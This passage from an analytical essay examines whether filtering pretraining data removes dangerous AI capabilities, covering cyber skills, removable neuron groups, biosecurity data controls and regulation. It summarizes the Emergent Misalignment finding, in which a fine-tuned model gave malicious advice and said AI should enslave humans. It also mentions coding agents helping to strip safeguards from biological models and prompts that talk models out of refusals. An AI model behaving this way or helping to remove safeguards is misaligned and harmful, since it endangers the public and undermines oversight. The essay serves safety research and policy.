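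Other evidence is mixed. The models in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* almost never combined two facts that they knew. But Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, whose training documents were in English, picked up some basic French from short quotations inside those documents. Direct examples like these, which a document filter misses, are probably a more common problem at present than inference from hints. Token filtering was designed to catch such fragments, but it would not catch hints like the distances to Paris.

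### When the general skill is the dangerous one

Filtering works best when the danger lies in specialised facts. Cyber capability is harder to remove this way. For example, a program might copy a user's name into a space with room for 20 characters without checking the length. A programmer fixing the program and an attacker trying to break in both need to notice this mistake. A model can learn to notice it from ordinary debugging lessons, without reading anything about attacks.

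Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experiment in which researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic gave a language model four removable groups of neurons, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. When the model trained on virology text, for example, only the virology neurons could change. The developer could later delete a group to remove the model's knowledge of that subject, or keep it for trusted users. Since each group could be kept or deleted, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model.

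In models with 50 million to five billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out the subject before training. Deletion also resisted later retraining about as well as filtering did. Anthropic has not used the deletion method in its products.

The researchers measured how well the model predicted text on each subject, not whether it could carry out a task, so the result doesn't show that they removed the ability to attack computers. A model without its cybersecurity neurons would be worse at predicting an article about a known attack but might still find a flaw in a program by reading the code. Anthropic itself warns that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

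If a model can attack software mainly because its developer trained it on security exercises, the developer can leave those exercises out. But if the skill follows from being good at programming, removing it would make the model a worse programmer, which few companies would accept. Studies that varied the share of code in pretraining found effects on tasks well outside programming, so security skill probably can't be cleanly separated from other skills. Filtering pretraining text also doesn't affect what a model later learns by trial and error on coding tasks.

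A useful experiment would train two strong coding models, one with security material and one with that material removed from every stage of training. Both would then look for flaws in software written after their training data ends. If the second model did nearly as well, filtering security text would achieve little beyond hiding details of known attacks.

General coding skill can also weaken filters in other fields. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents could help people remove the safeguards from open biological models. On this view, filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. Even if a developer removes every dangerous sequence from a biological model's training data, the model's safety may still depend on how well another company's model can program.

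### Conduct can spread as well

Transfer can change how a model behaves without giving it any new ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples contained the same kind of code but the user had asked for it for a security class, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

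GPT-4o could already write such answers, so the training transferred conduct rather than capability, which calls for different safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no specific knowledge. This fits earlier experiments in which some models trained on text filtered for toxicity were easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text.

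### What current rules and tests assume

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. One of the summary's main purposes is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The official template covers the main datasets, the kinds of data and the most heavily used web domains, but not the number of documents on each subject.

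Judging danger from such a summary requires assuming that broad sources reveal specific skills. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models are a counterexample. Their training data came from the same collections of web pages, so their summaries would look nearly identical, although their knowledge of biological threats was very different. A summary could show that a developer had used a large virology database, but not how well a filter had worked, let alone which skills had come from unrelated data.

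Developers publish little else on the subject. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the experiment for general readers, notes that no developer had described its filtering method, how much data it removed, or how much this changed the model's abilities.

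Proposals to restrict biological data depend on a stronger assumption. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes training data as "intimately tied" to a model's capabilities and proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each level. More than 100 researchers have endorsed similar controls, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues for them. Most biological data would stay open. The main concern is data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.

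Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) states the assumption more bluntly, reporting that AI systems can only create applications based on what is in their training data. Maiwald and colleagues' results show that this is too strong, since roughly a third of the improvement on viral proteins came without any viral proteins in the training data. But the proposals depend only on models doing much worse without the restricted data, which has been the case so far.

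Capability tests measure what the finished model can do, regardless of where a skill came from. O'Brien and colleagues quote several developers' conclusions from 2025. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google thought that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the following months might reach the company's critical level for helping novices.

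Such tests can detect transfer that nobody predicted from the data, but only if someone thinks to test for the skill. They also depend on testers being able to draw out everything the model can do. Testers who didn't provide search tools would have missed how well O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used supplied documents. For an open-weight model, testers also have to account for further training, because the developer can't recall the model if somebody improves it later.

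### The case for and against data controls

Filtering takes little compute, does little damage to other abilities and lasts longer than most safeguards that developers add after training. A clever prompt can persuade a model to drop a refusal, but not to reveal information it never learned. The effect of filtering has so far grown with model size, and it can be quite narrow, at least for proteins.

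The argument for restricting data is strongest when the data isn't public yet. If a public database is filtered out of a model's training data, anyone who trains the model further can still use it. If the owners of new laboratory measurements control access to them, nobody else has the data to train on. Maiwald and colleagues consider their results encouraging for this kind of control, even though they found filtering alone easy to reverse.

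Data controls also have drawbacks. The restricted data may be useful for designing vaccines, and researchers will need it most urgently during an outbreak, when the case for restricting it is also strong. Compliance is voluntary for many developers. The models in *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, for instance, were trained on sequences from human pathogens. The paper argues that the risk is low because the models analyse sequences rather than generate them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on private or state-controlled datasets might be able to do.

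Relying on data controls alone would be a mistake, mainly because they limit a model's knowledge more reliably than its general skills. A developer who has filtered out virology has good reason to expect the model to know less virology, but much less reason to expect that it can't reason about a virology paper, write software to analyse it or find a flaw in someone else's program. Developers have to test for those abilities in the finished model, with the tools and documents that its users will have.
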